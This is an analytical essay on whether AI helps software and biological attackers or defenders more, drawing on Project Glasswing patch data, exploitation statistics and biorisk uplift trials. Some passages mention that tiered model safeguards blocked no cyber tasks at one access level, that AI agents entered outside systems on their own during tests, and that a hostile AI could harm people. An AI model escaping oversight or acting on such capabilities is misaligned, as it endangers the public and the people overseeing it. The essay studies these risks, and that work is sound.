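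In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier concludes that AI of this kind favors defenders, on the same condition that they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. That condition may often not be met. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, only 126 of the more than 23,000 findings from Anthropic's Project Glasswing had led to entries in the public catalog of flaws, although an entry is not the same as a repair.

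A low repair rate is less damaging if defenders can try again. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models repeated rounds of testing and repair. If there are finitely many possible attacks, each unblocked attack has at least a probability ε of being found in every round, and repairs work and last, the defender eventually blocks them all. With ten attacks and ε = 10%, the paper's bound guarantees a 95% chance of finishing within 53 rounds. If only half the repairs succeed and the failures do no harm, the bound rises to 106 rounds, but the defender still eventually blocks every attack. A failed patch that engineers retry the next month therefore only prolongs the dangerous period, whereas a flaw in a device that nobody maintains stays open permanently.

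### When the flaws keep coming

The original model also assumes a fixed stock of flaws and a single round of searching. Some defenders think the stock is small enough that they can find every flaw. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that version 150 of the Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

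The data-transfer tool curl may be an example of a program with few vulnerabilities left to find. People and earlier AI tools had already helped fix hundreds of its bugs. CyberScoop reports that when Mythos scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code, it flagged five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and that human reviewers accepted only one, which was of low severity. But a short list of findings can also mean that the tool has reached its limits, and a later model might find more in the same code.

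Programs also change, and each new feature can bring new flaws. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set of possible attacks keeps growing without limit, the defender may eventually block each attack yet never have all of them blocked at once. This fits AI systems especially well, because the same progress that improves defense also makes new attacks possible. For example, a model that accepts longer conversations or controls more tools is open to attacks that were impossible before.

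*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which new flaws arrive continually. Each flaw attracts attackers, who attract others, until the defender has discovered and patched it. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the growth rate of attackers is lower than both the defender's discovery rate and the amount by which its patching rate exceeds the rate at which new flaws arrive.

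In their example, attackers multiply at a rate of 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20. The average flaw is exploited 34 times. Doubling the AI capability of both sides raises spare patching capacity to 1.20 and the discovery rate to 0.50, but it also raises the attackers' growth rate to 0.55. Discovery is now slower than the attackers' growth, so a few flaws stay hidden long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers, which makes the expected number of exploits infinite.

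More AI on both sides wouldn't rescue this defender. By the same formulas, the expected number of exploits is finite only if the multiplier applied to both sides is between about 0.92 and 1.67. More capability therefore helps defense first and attack later in this case, the opposite of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, but this result depends heavily on the starting numbers. If discovery had begun at a rate above 0.40, the rate at which each attacker draws in others, no equal boost would have made the expected number infinite. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the number of exploits stays finite at any speed.

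The remaining assumption, that the two sides' finds are unrelated, is probably too pessimistic for defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted that attackers and defenders might find the same flaws more often when they use automated tools than when people do the searching. That would help defenders, who can fix the flaws that both sides find. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writes that the developers of Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, receive reports of maybe a third of valid security bugs more than once. These reports come from people trying to help, so they don't directly measure how often attackers find the same bugs. But if others can easily repeat a discovery, a defender has less time to patch the flaw before someone exploits it. Bagnall adds that language models make it easier to build an attack from the patch itself, which endangers anyone who installs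 it late.

### Where the pattern should fail

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce offensive-then-defensive scaling. Fully covering any one point must stop attacks there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be likely to find a poorly covered point. The attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and fail otherwise.

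Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles, each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and each surviving missile hits with probability Q. The expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). If P is 80% and Q is 50%, ten interceptors against ten missiles allow one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred allow ten. Growth on both sides favors the attacker without limit unless the ship can surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, but interceptors packed that closely would get in one another's way. Drones can hover and coordinate, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think a defending swarm might be able to form such a wall, though they are far from certain.

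They leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest why defense could be harder there. A software attacker searches for existing flaws, which the defender can also look for, but someone who designs pathogens can keep creating new ones. Chris Said argues in the discussion of Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that hundreds of new viruses might require hundreds of vaccines, and people would have to fall back on isolation or on sterilizing the air with ultraviolet light. Those measures are unattractive, but they work against many pathogens at once, so in principle they could protect against the full range of threats where vaccines could not.

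Delay is also dangerous when an attack can spread by itself. If an outbreak doubles every five days, a 50-day wait for a countermeasure lets it grow about a thousandfold. Another commenter, finm, notes that a fixed delay in defense may matter little until attacks become fast, and then matter a great deal. The time a factory needs to make a vaccine is one such delay.

The pattern is also not very reassuring when one successful attack is enough. If each side finds exactly x of the ten flaws at random, the attacker has no zero day only when both sides find the same ones. At x = 5, the chance of that is 1 in 252, so the attacker almost certainly has a way in. At x = 9, the expected number of zero days has fallen from 2.5 to 0.9, but the attacker still has a 90% chance of having at least one. The average number of openings is a reasonable measure of danger for ordinary crime, but for an attack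 that could cause a catastrophe, the chance of having at least one opening matters more, and that chance stays high until the defender has found all ten flaws. The danger grows further as capabilities reach more actors who want to use such an opening.

Defenders can respond by making sure that no single flaw is enough to let an intruder in. If an intruder must get past ten independent barriers and has a 50% chance at each, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Raising the chance at each barrier to 60% makes success about six times as likely. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) similarly finds that the number of attacks layered defenses can handle changes exponentially with how quickly defenders detect intruders relative to how quickly intruders get past a barrier. Layers are therefore powerful, but much of their benefit can be lost if AI helps attackers even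 modestly more than defenders. Defenders can also slow intruders down, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions.

Direct contests give some reason to doubt that attackers always have the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted AI agents against each other in live hacking competitions. When defenders had to block attacks while keeping their services running, their success rate did not differ significantly from the rate at which attackers first broke in. This doesn't prove the rates are equal. The competitions also used a fixed set of actively defended machines, while many real systems have nobody actively defending them.

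### Whether the balance moves at all

Tabarrok argues that technology has rarely shifted the balance between attackers and defenders very far, though all these models imply that it can. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no visible rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war per head of population swing widely between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to airstrikes. He argues that this is because most attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker has secrets to protect, so a technology that favors attack doesn't give either side a lasting advantage.

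He later added an economic argument in *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*. Accurate rifles made it much easier to kill a president from a distance, but the security services responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any effective protection that costs less than the carriers it would lose. The new weapon therefore costs the defender at most the value at risk.

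Critics objected first to the measurements. Ben Stewart pointed to cannons, which ended the dominance of castles, and to the machine guns and barbed wire that favored defenders in the First World War. O'Keefe's *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that war deaths don't measure the balance, because a strong defense can prolong a war and increase deaths. Cybercrime losses can also mislead. If people put online only what they think they can protect, losses can stay stable while the balance changes greatly.

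O'Keefe also notes that the deadliest conflicts have become deadlier. No war before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide in a year, but several wars a century did so afterward. A reader replied that later wars involved more of the planet at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed about 4.5% of the country's population but barely affected the global rate. This reply casts doubt on the claim that weapons explain the trend, but it is less reassuring about catastrophe, because conflicts that involve the whole world at once are the ones that could kill a large share of humanity.

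The disagreement matters most for attackers who have nothing to defend. Wei Dai observed that someone who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen doesn't need to protect anything afterward, so Tabarrok's explanation for stability doesn't apply to them. O'Keefe extends the point to a hostile AI, which might poison the air without harming itself if it no longer needed people to keep it running. The commenter gwern added that states have never built some feasible nuclear weapons because they had no sane use for them. Fewer than ten states may ever have had that choice, so their restraint is weak evidence of what a larger and more varied group would do.

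Tabarrok's case is persuasive for rich defenders who face repeated attacks, since they can learn from early losses and fund a response. But it doesn't show that they will adjust in time. A society that an attacker has destroyed or permanently subdued can't adapt afterwards, as a president's guards can after an assassination. O'Keefe makes the same objection, that a temporary advantage is enough for a lasting conquest. So even if the balance between attackers and defenders always returns to its old level, temporary shifts in the attackers' favor can add a great deal to cumulative risk.

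### Institutions and strategy

A different objection is that technology matters less than what states and organizations do with it. The Course Correct, a newsletter on catastrophic risk, calls the idea of a single offense-defense balance a misconception. It gives the hypothetical example of a country that fortifies its borders against one neighbor's army. A second neighbor has a contagious bioweapon that it has never dared to use, because the disease would spread back to its own people. The fortifications would keep the disease inside the fortified country, so the second neighbor could now use the weapon. They protect the country from the first neighbor but make conflict with the second far more dangerous.

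Historians and theorists also disagree about whether an advantage for defense keeps the peace. Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997) concludes that, for changes in military technology and organization, the record suggests easier attack makes war less likely, contrary to the conventional view. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2021) models two states choosing how heavily to arm. It finds that states are best off when defense has a strong advantage, but that a moderate offensive advantage can be worse for them than an extreme one. A partial shift toward defense may therefore leave states worse off.

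These arguments concern governments that can bargain, threaten and form alliances. They apply less to a lone attacker with a pathogen, where it is clear who is defending. The Course Correct accepts that some defensive technologies are promising there. Institutions still matter in such cases because they determine the inputs to the models. For example, whether a hospital installs a patch depends as much on its budget and staff as on the quality of the AI that found the flaw.

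*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in defense. If AI raises the attacker's effort in the ten-flaw program from 1 to 10 while the defender's stays at 1, expected zero days rise from 0.9 to 9. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open which side AI helps more, and says the answer depends partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards. It says one reason defenders may adopt AI later than attackers is that operators of critical systems need assurance that a tool is reliable, and there is no standard way to provide it, while a criminal can rerun a tool that fails.

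## Software security: more flaws found, few fixed

Software offers the best data on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because public catalogs list newly found flaws and security firms record when attackers first use them. But the data cover only the first months of very capable tools, so the fullest account of where the risk is heading is still a forecast. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, a National Academies consultation for US decision-makers published in June 2026, predicts that attackers will gain first and defenders possibly later.

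Their main reason is that AI can compress attack work into fewer steps more easily than defense work. An attacker looks for a flaw, writes code that exploits it and perhaps sends an employee a convincing false message. A model can do much of this in one run, and the attacker usually loses little if an attempt fails. Defenders have to protect every possible point of entry, because an attacker needs only one. They also have to monitor many systems, work out which alerts are real, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking services people depend on.

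Suppose an attack takes 20 days, 18 of them spent on searching and writing code. A repair takes 60 days, with 10 spent on searching and writing and 50 on testing, approvals and installation. If AI makes searching and writing ten times as fast for both sides, the attack takes about 4 days and the repair takes 51. If both sides start on the same day, the time between the attack being ready and the repair being complete grows from 40 days to about 47, even though the defender is also faster.

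If AI also made testing and installation ten times as fast, the repair would take 6 days, leaving the attacker only about 2 days. The National Academies describe such a future, in which AI continuously checks a network, patches it and responds to intrusions. Defenders can give such a system a full picture of their own network, which attackers would struggle to get. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) quotes one of the authors, Paul England, who is "cautiously optimistic" about the long run and thinks the main task is to shorten the dangerous period before it.

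The forecast is that the risk will rise and then fall, but it doesn't include dates or an estimate of the peak. The National Academies acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends. They draw a parallel with the late 1990s, when companies connected computers to the internet faster than they secured them, and better practices, reporting rules and insurance emerged only after major break-ins. The parallel is only partly comforting, because a society can learn this way only from harms it can recover from.

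### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it expected others to have similar models soon. According to its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to large technology companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million in free use.

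The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

A progress report from May 22 with the same title, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), counts more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. By October the total was much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from partners between April and July. Anthropic based this figure on a survey of only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

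Outsiders can't check the partners' total, but there is independent evidence of a surge. Epoch AI, a research group, counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 major organizations reported to the CVE catalog, the standard public list of known flaws. The June 2026 count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI notes that some of the rise may have come from greater interest in looking for bugs.

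Early access helps defenders only as long as attackers lack equally good tools. In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On that estimate, the defenders' head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

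It is also hard to give defenders a tool that attackers couldn't use. Anthropic now offers vetted security teams several levels of access. The Hacker News describes a test of 50 cyber tasks in which the safeguards at the most restricted level blocked 46. At the next level, for teams that run authorized attacks on their own or their clients' systems, the safeguards blocked none, which leaves vetting as almost the only barrier to misuse. The model completed 34 of the tasks at that level, as many as with no safeguards at all.

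### Where repairs get stuck

Most partners fix their own software without publishing the details, so the public can follow repairs only in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans such projects itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the first public count. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 that it knew of. These figures can be compared with those on the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

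| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, while the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, the total number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about 3. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Some of those reports will turn out to need no repair, so the backlog is a better measure of the workload than of the danger.

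In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that developers customarily get before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers patch without announcing it, so the count misses those patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

The first reason has since weakened. By late August, all 1,596 flaws reported by May had passed the 90-day mark. Even if all 629 patches belonged to that first batch, maintainers would have patched only about 39% of it in more than five months. The maximum share would be somewhat higher if Anthropic later removed duplicates from the batch or missed many quiet patches. In the ten-flaw model, better tools on both sides eventually favor defenders only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. Open-source maintainers seem to be below that so far,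 though they may still fix more of the flaws.

The work is delayed at several points. Before reporting most serious flaws, Anthropic passes them to one of six outside security firms, which reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reviewed flaws had reached maintainers. The rest include duplicates, but Anthropic says that many confirmed bugs are waiting because nobody has had time to report them. Once a flaw is reported, a maintainer has to design a patch and users have to install it. In the May data, designing a patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average.

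In October, Anthropic moved part of this work to the maintainers, who can now ask its new OSS Scanner for AI-written reports that no person has checked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) gives results from an early version, in which Claude rated 97 findings as serious. Testers judged 85 of them fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

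The developers of curl, by contrast, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Mythos had earlier found only one minor vulnerability in curl. A project with few serious flaws left, as curl may be, still has to read every report, so the best-maintained projects can benefit least from the time they spend.

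Exaggerated severity ratings make it harder for volunteers with little time to decide what to fix first, because they can't use the ratings to prioritize if nearly every flaw is rated urgent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

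Repairs go faster where the people who receive a report control the code and have the staff to fix it. In three weeks, companies used another Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software, over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by the same date. Checking flaws carefully before reporting them also seems to help. *Glasswing* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, describes the site's own project, which verified each of 120 AI-found flaws before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample covers only 15 software projects, and nobody has shown that such careful checking is feasible for 38,000 candidate flaws.

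AI can write patches as well as find flaws, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos for both. But work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode, cited by The Hacker News, shows that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. Someone therefore has to check each patch, and the shortage of human attention again causes delay. An organization can remove that delay by letting AI install its own patches unchecked, but it then relies on the AI's judgment when a mistake would reach every user.

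### Disagreements over the count

Several critics think Glasswing's results are worse than the dashboard suggests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that on November 2, Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, adds that the number fixed had risen by only 15 since September.

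The 217 and the dashboard's 629 come from different counts of the same program. KIberblick explains that the larger number includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the smaller counts only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard's count was 421 in September, so by that measure maintainers patched about 208 more flaws in two months, compared with VulnCheck's count of 15 for the same period. The dashboard is probably the better guide to repairs, but it shows patches for only one in eight reported flaws.

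Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 mostly reflects better bookkeeping. VulnCheck reads the jump as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws before Anthropic discloses them, which would matter a great deal because attackers could be among those people. Garrity's September check offers more direct evidence of rediscovery. Of the flaws whose details were public by then, maintainers had patched 18 before Anthropic told them.

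In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was skeptical of the project, though he concluded elsewhere that this kind of AI favors defenders if they can patch quickly. He denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He found it strange that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, and wrote that there was "something fishy" about data whose details Anthropic would not release. One reader replied that without those details, nobody could rule out that Mythos was better.

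Some of the secrecy is normal, because publishing an unpatched flaw would show attackers where to strike. Anthropic's ledger partly makes up for this by listing a digital fingerprint of each finding, which anyone can check against the details once they are published. This stops Anthropic from rewriting a finding afterward, but it doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious. The outside firms' 94.2% confirmation rate is also limited evidence, because it covers only the sixth of the candidates that they reviewed and counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers see no need to fix.

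Schneier's complaint applies most to the largest number, the 129,000 partner flaws. That figure comes from a survey, and Anthropic has not published how many of the flaws the partners fixed. It exceeds the 93,450 flaws added to the public catalog in 2026 up to November 9, which suggests that companies handle most of the partner flaws internally. If they fix nearly all of them, Glasswing may have made major software much safer with little public record of the work, but if they fix one in eight, it has mainly produced a long list of mostly unfixed flaws. Mozilla's 271 repairs in one version of Firefox are evidence for the better case, as is Anthropic's report that a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Both companies are well staffed, so they may not be typical.

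### How many flaws attackers use

An unpatched flaw does harm only if someone exploits it, and most flaws are never exploited. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) looked for evidence of attacks on 1,061 flaws found with AI. By the end of June, attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws. Garrity concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others. In November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 cataloged flaws that it attributes to Anthropic.

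The 1.3% and the 1.4% measure slightly different things. The first tracks a fixed group of flaws, many of them only months old, and can only rise as attackers exploit more of them. The second is the number of flaws first seen exploited in the half-year, including old ones, divided by the number newly published in that half-year. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence, though it counts against the idea that AI was mainly finding flaws that criminals could use at once.

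The 1.4% is down sharply from 2.7% in the second half of 2023, but a smaller share doesn't mean the danger declined. The number of flaws that attackers were newly seen using rose by 10% over the previous half-year, to 495, while the number of newly published flaws rose by 45%. The rounded figures imply that attackers went from exploiting about 450 flaws, against some 24,000 published, to exploiting 495, against some 35,000. The share fell by about a quarter over that half-year because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number exploited.

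The share of published flaws that attackers exploit could fall even if nothing became safer. If defenders used AI to publish another 35,000 flaws that no attacker would ever use, the share would halve to 0.7%, but companies would suffer as many break-ins as before. The number of exploited flaws is a better measure of safety, though it isn't a count of attacks, since criminals may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

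The figures on how quickly attackers exploit published flaws are mixed. Flaws first seen exploited in the first half of 2026 had been public for a median of 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within a month of publication was about 200, as in the two previous years. The acceleration therefore seems to come mainly from flaws that attackers used to take several months to exploit. Part of it may be due to the surge in publication, which gives attackers more recently published flaws to choose from.

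These numbers all depend on who is looking for attacks and reporting them. In the first half of 2026, 79 different organizations were first to report an attack on some flaw. VulnCheck's own decoy computers recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495 flaws. Garrity attributes part of an earlier jump in 2024 to companies that began cataloging flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress much more systematically. A 10% rise is small enough that a similar change in reporting could explain it, or could have hidden a larger rise.

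### Organizations that patch late

The averages also combine organizations that are improving quickly with others that may be hardly improving. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls the second group "trailing-edge organizations". They depend on old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. In a UK government survey that the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained any staff in security during the past year.

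Neglect of this kind has often been a reasonable risk. Until recently, an attack needed skilled people at many steps. There were fewer of these people than vulnerable companies, and they favored the most profitable targets. Suppose an attack on a dental practice has a 10% chance of yielding a $30,000 ransom. The attack yields $3,000 on average, so a criminal whose time and tools cost $5,000 will leave the practice alone. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the practice is as well defended as before.

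Nadya Bliss, who helped write the National Academies' consultation, says in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to launch a sophisticated attack.

Faster exploitation especially hurts organizations that patch slowly. A company that installs every patch 100 days after publication would have patched before more than half of first known exploits in 2025, but before fewer than half in early 2026. US government guidance now calls for installing some patches within three days when the danger is high, a deadline few small companies could meet.

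Large companies' progress in fixing flaws can make this worse, because attackers can use AI to work backward from a published patch to the flaw it fixes. When software makers fix five times as many flaws, customers who install updates promptly are safer, but those who don't are running software with five times as many published weaknesses. The wave of AI-found bugs has also led curl to accept reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, according to KIberblick. That saves the developers time but lets attackers read the reports before a fix exists.

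Some of the large companies' progress reaches small ones without any effort from them. A shop that runs its website on a major cloud service benefits when the provider patches its machines, and phones usually update themselves. But not everything is updated this way. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. The developers have patched the library, but the patch protects a device only after someone installs it, and Anthropic warns that its count of patches doesn't show how many users have done so.

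Attackers' targets in early 2026 fit this pattern. A third of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities were in content management systems, the programs that run ordinary websites. Many of those were in WordPress add-ons. Small organizations rely heavily on such software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that these organizations will eventually spend more on security, but mostly after attackers have done them substantial damage.

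### Ordinary attacks and catastrophic ones

Recorded ordinary attacks rose modestly up to mid-2026. This doesn't refute the National Academies' forecast, because the conditions it depends on had hardly begun. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The exploitation figures end in June, so they cover only the first few months of outside use, when mainly defenders had Mythos. Attackers also often take months or years to exploit a published flaw. The figures for 2027, when Anthropic expects many companies to have comparable models, will be a much better test of the forecast.

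We could learn little about the risk of catastrophe even from a complete record of ordinary attacks. Most known exploitation is by criminals who want money, and they reuse what works until someone notices. A government that is saving its most useful flaws for a war leaves them unused, so they don't appear on any list of known exploited flaws until it attacks. The number of these saved flaws could double without changing the 1.4%.

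The lists also count every flaw equally, so an exploited flaw in a WordPress add-on counts as much as one that shut down a continent's electricity would. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on the code of most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. That would be a disaster, but it would become a catastrophe in the full sense only through something else, such as a nuclear launch system, a long collapse of food and power supplies, or an AI system that already controls a great deal. The exploitation figures don't measure how well any of these systems would withstand an attack. They also don't cover the AI agents that have entered outside systems on their own during tests.

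Faster repair could lower the risk of ordinary attacks while raising the risk of catastrophe. The surest way to shorten the 51-day repair in the earlier example is to let AI test and install patches across whole networks without waiting for people. Thousands of organizations would then be safer from common thieves, but they might all depend on a few AI systems with the power to change their software. Someone who took over a shared patching system could reach all of its customers in one night, whereas a careless administrator today endangers one company. The National Academies warn that attackers could manipulate automated security decisions, and VulnCheck lists 28 flaws in AI products that attackers were first seen exploiting in the first half of 2026.

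## Biological risk: help for attackers and for defenders

Slow repair is an even bigger problem in biology than in software. A software company can send a patch to millions of devices overnight, whereas a vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured and be given to people one at a time. But attackers also have slow physical work to do, which is probably a large part of why deliberate epidemics are so rare.

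For an attack to cause an epidemic, someone must want to cause one, make a workable plan, get materials, produce a pathogen and release it where it can spread. The epidemic becomes large only if health authorities notice it late or fail to contain it. AI can already help with planning and may later help with laboratory work, first by giving advice and then by running the machines. Defenders can use AI to recognize dangerous DNA orders, spot unfamiliar pathogens in sewage and design vaccines.

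Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the biosecurity researcher David Manheim, who says that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the necessary expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will supply that expertise to malicious but otherwise average people and let experts do more damage.

Olvera replies in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker has to succeed at every step. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is less than 1%. AI helps mainly with the research and planning at the start. If it raised the chance of success at two of the seven steps to 90%, the overall chance would still be 2.5%.

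But small gains at every step multiply, as they do for a hacker facing layered defenses. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 71%, the overall chance would reach 9%, so modest help with every step is more dangerous than excellent help with a few. The gains probably compound less than this in practice, because the steps aren't independent and a person who is good at one laboratory task is usually good at the next. Still, the danger depends heavily on whether AI helps only with desk work or also with laboratory work.

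### Answering questions and doing the work

AI is already better than most specialists at answering questions about laboratory problems. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts scored 22% on average on the parts they took, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who used AI scored 28%, which is better than the experts but only about half of what the models scored on their own.

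Novices with AI also do much better than those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten had no scientific background and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and most of them did one longer coding task. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it.

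The best evidence on laboratory work is much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in summer 2025. Active Site randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could search the web, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions.

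Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on single tasks. 69% of them managed to grow human cells, against 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also got through each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a combined analysis, which the team designed after seeing how few people finished, the estimated uplift on a typical task was about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a small disadvantage to 2.6-fold.

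So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The result is good evidence against a very large uplift in mid-2025, but it is compatible with a modest one. It also provides little evidence about the other steps an attacker would have to take, because the participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

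Whether future models will help more depends on why these ones helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the physical skills that people learn by watching and practicing. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that the models were often wrong. They recommended incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and novices couldn't tell. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, and the research institute RAND later analyzed the participants' conversations and found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, better chatbots would change little. But developers work hard to reduce wrong answers, so the reassuring result may not last.

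The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial of newer ones has appeared. Smaller trials don't fill the gap. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials with eight and ten participants. The first found no evidence of uplift, and the second found a trend in favor of AI but was too small to establish it. In another controlled trial, the uplift was 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Claude Sonnet 4, but the researchers reported only the ratios.

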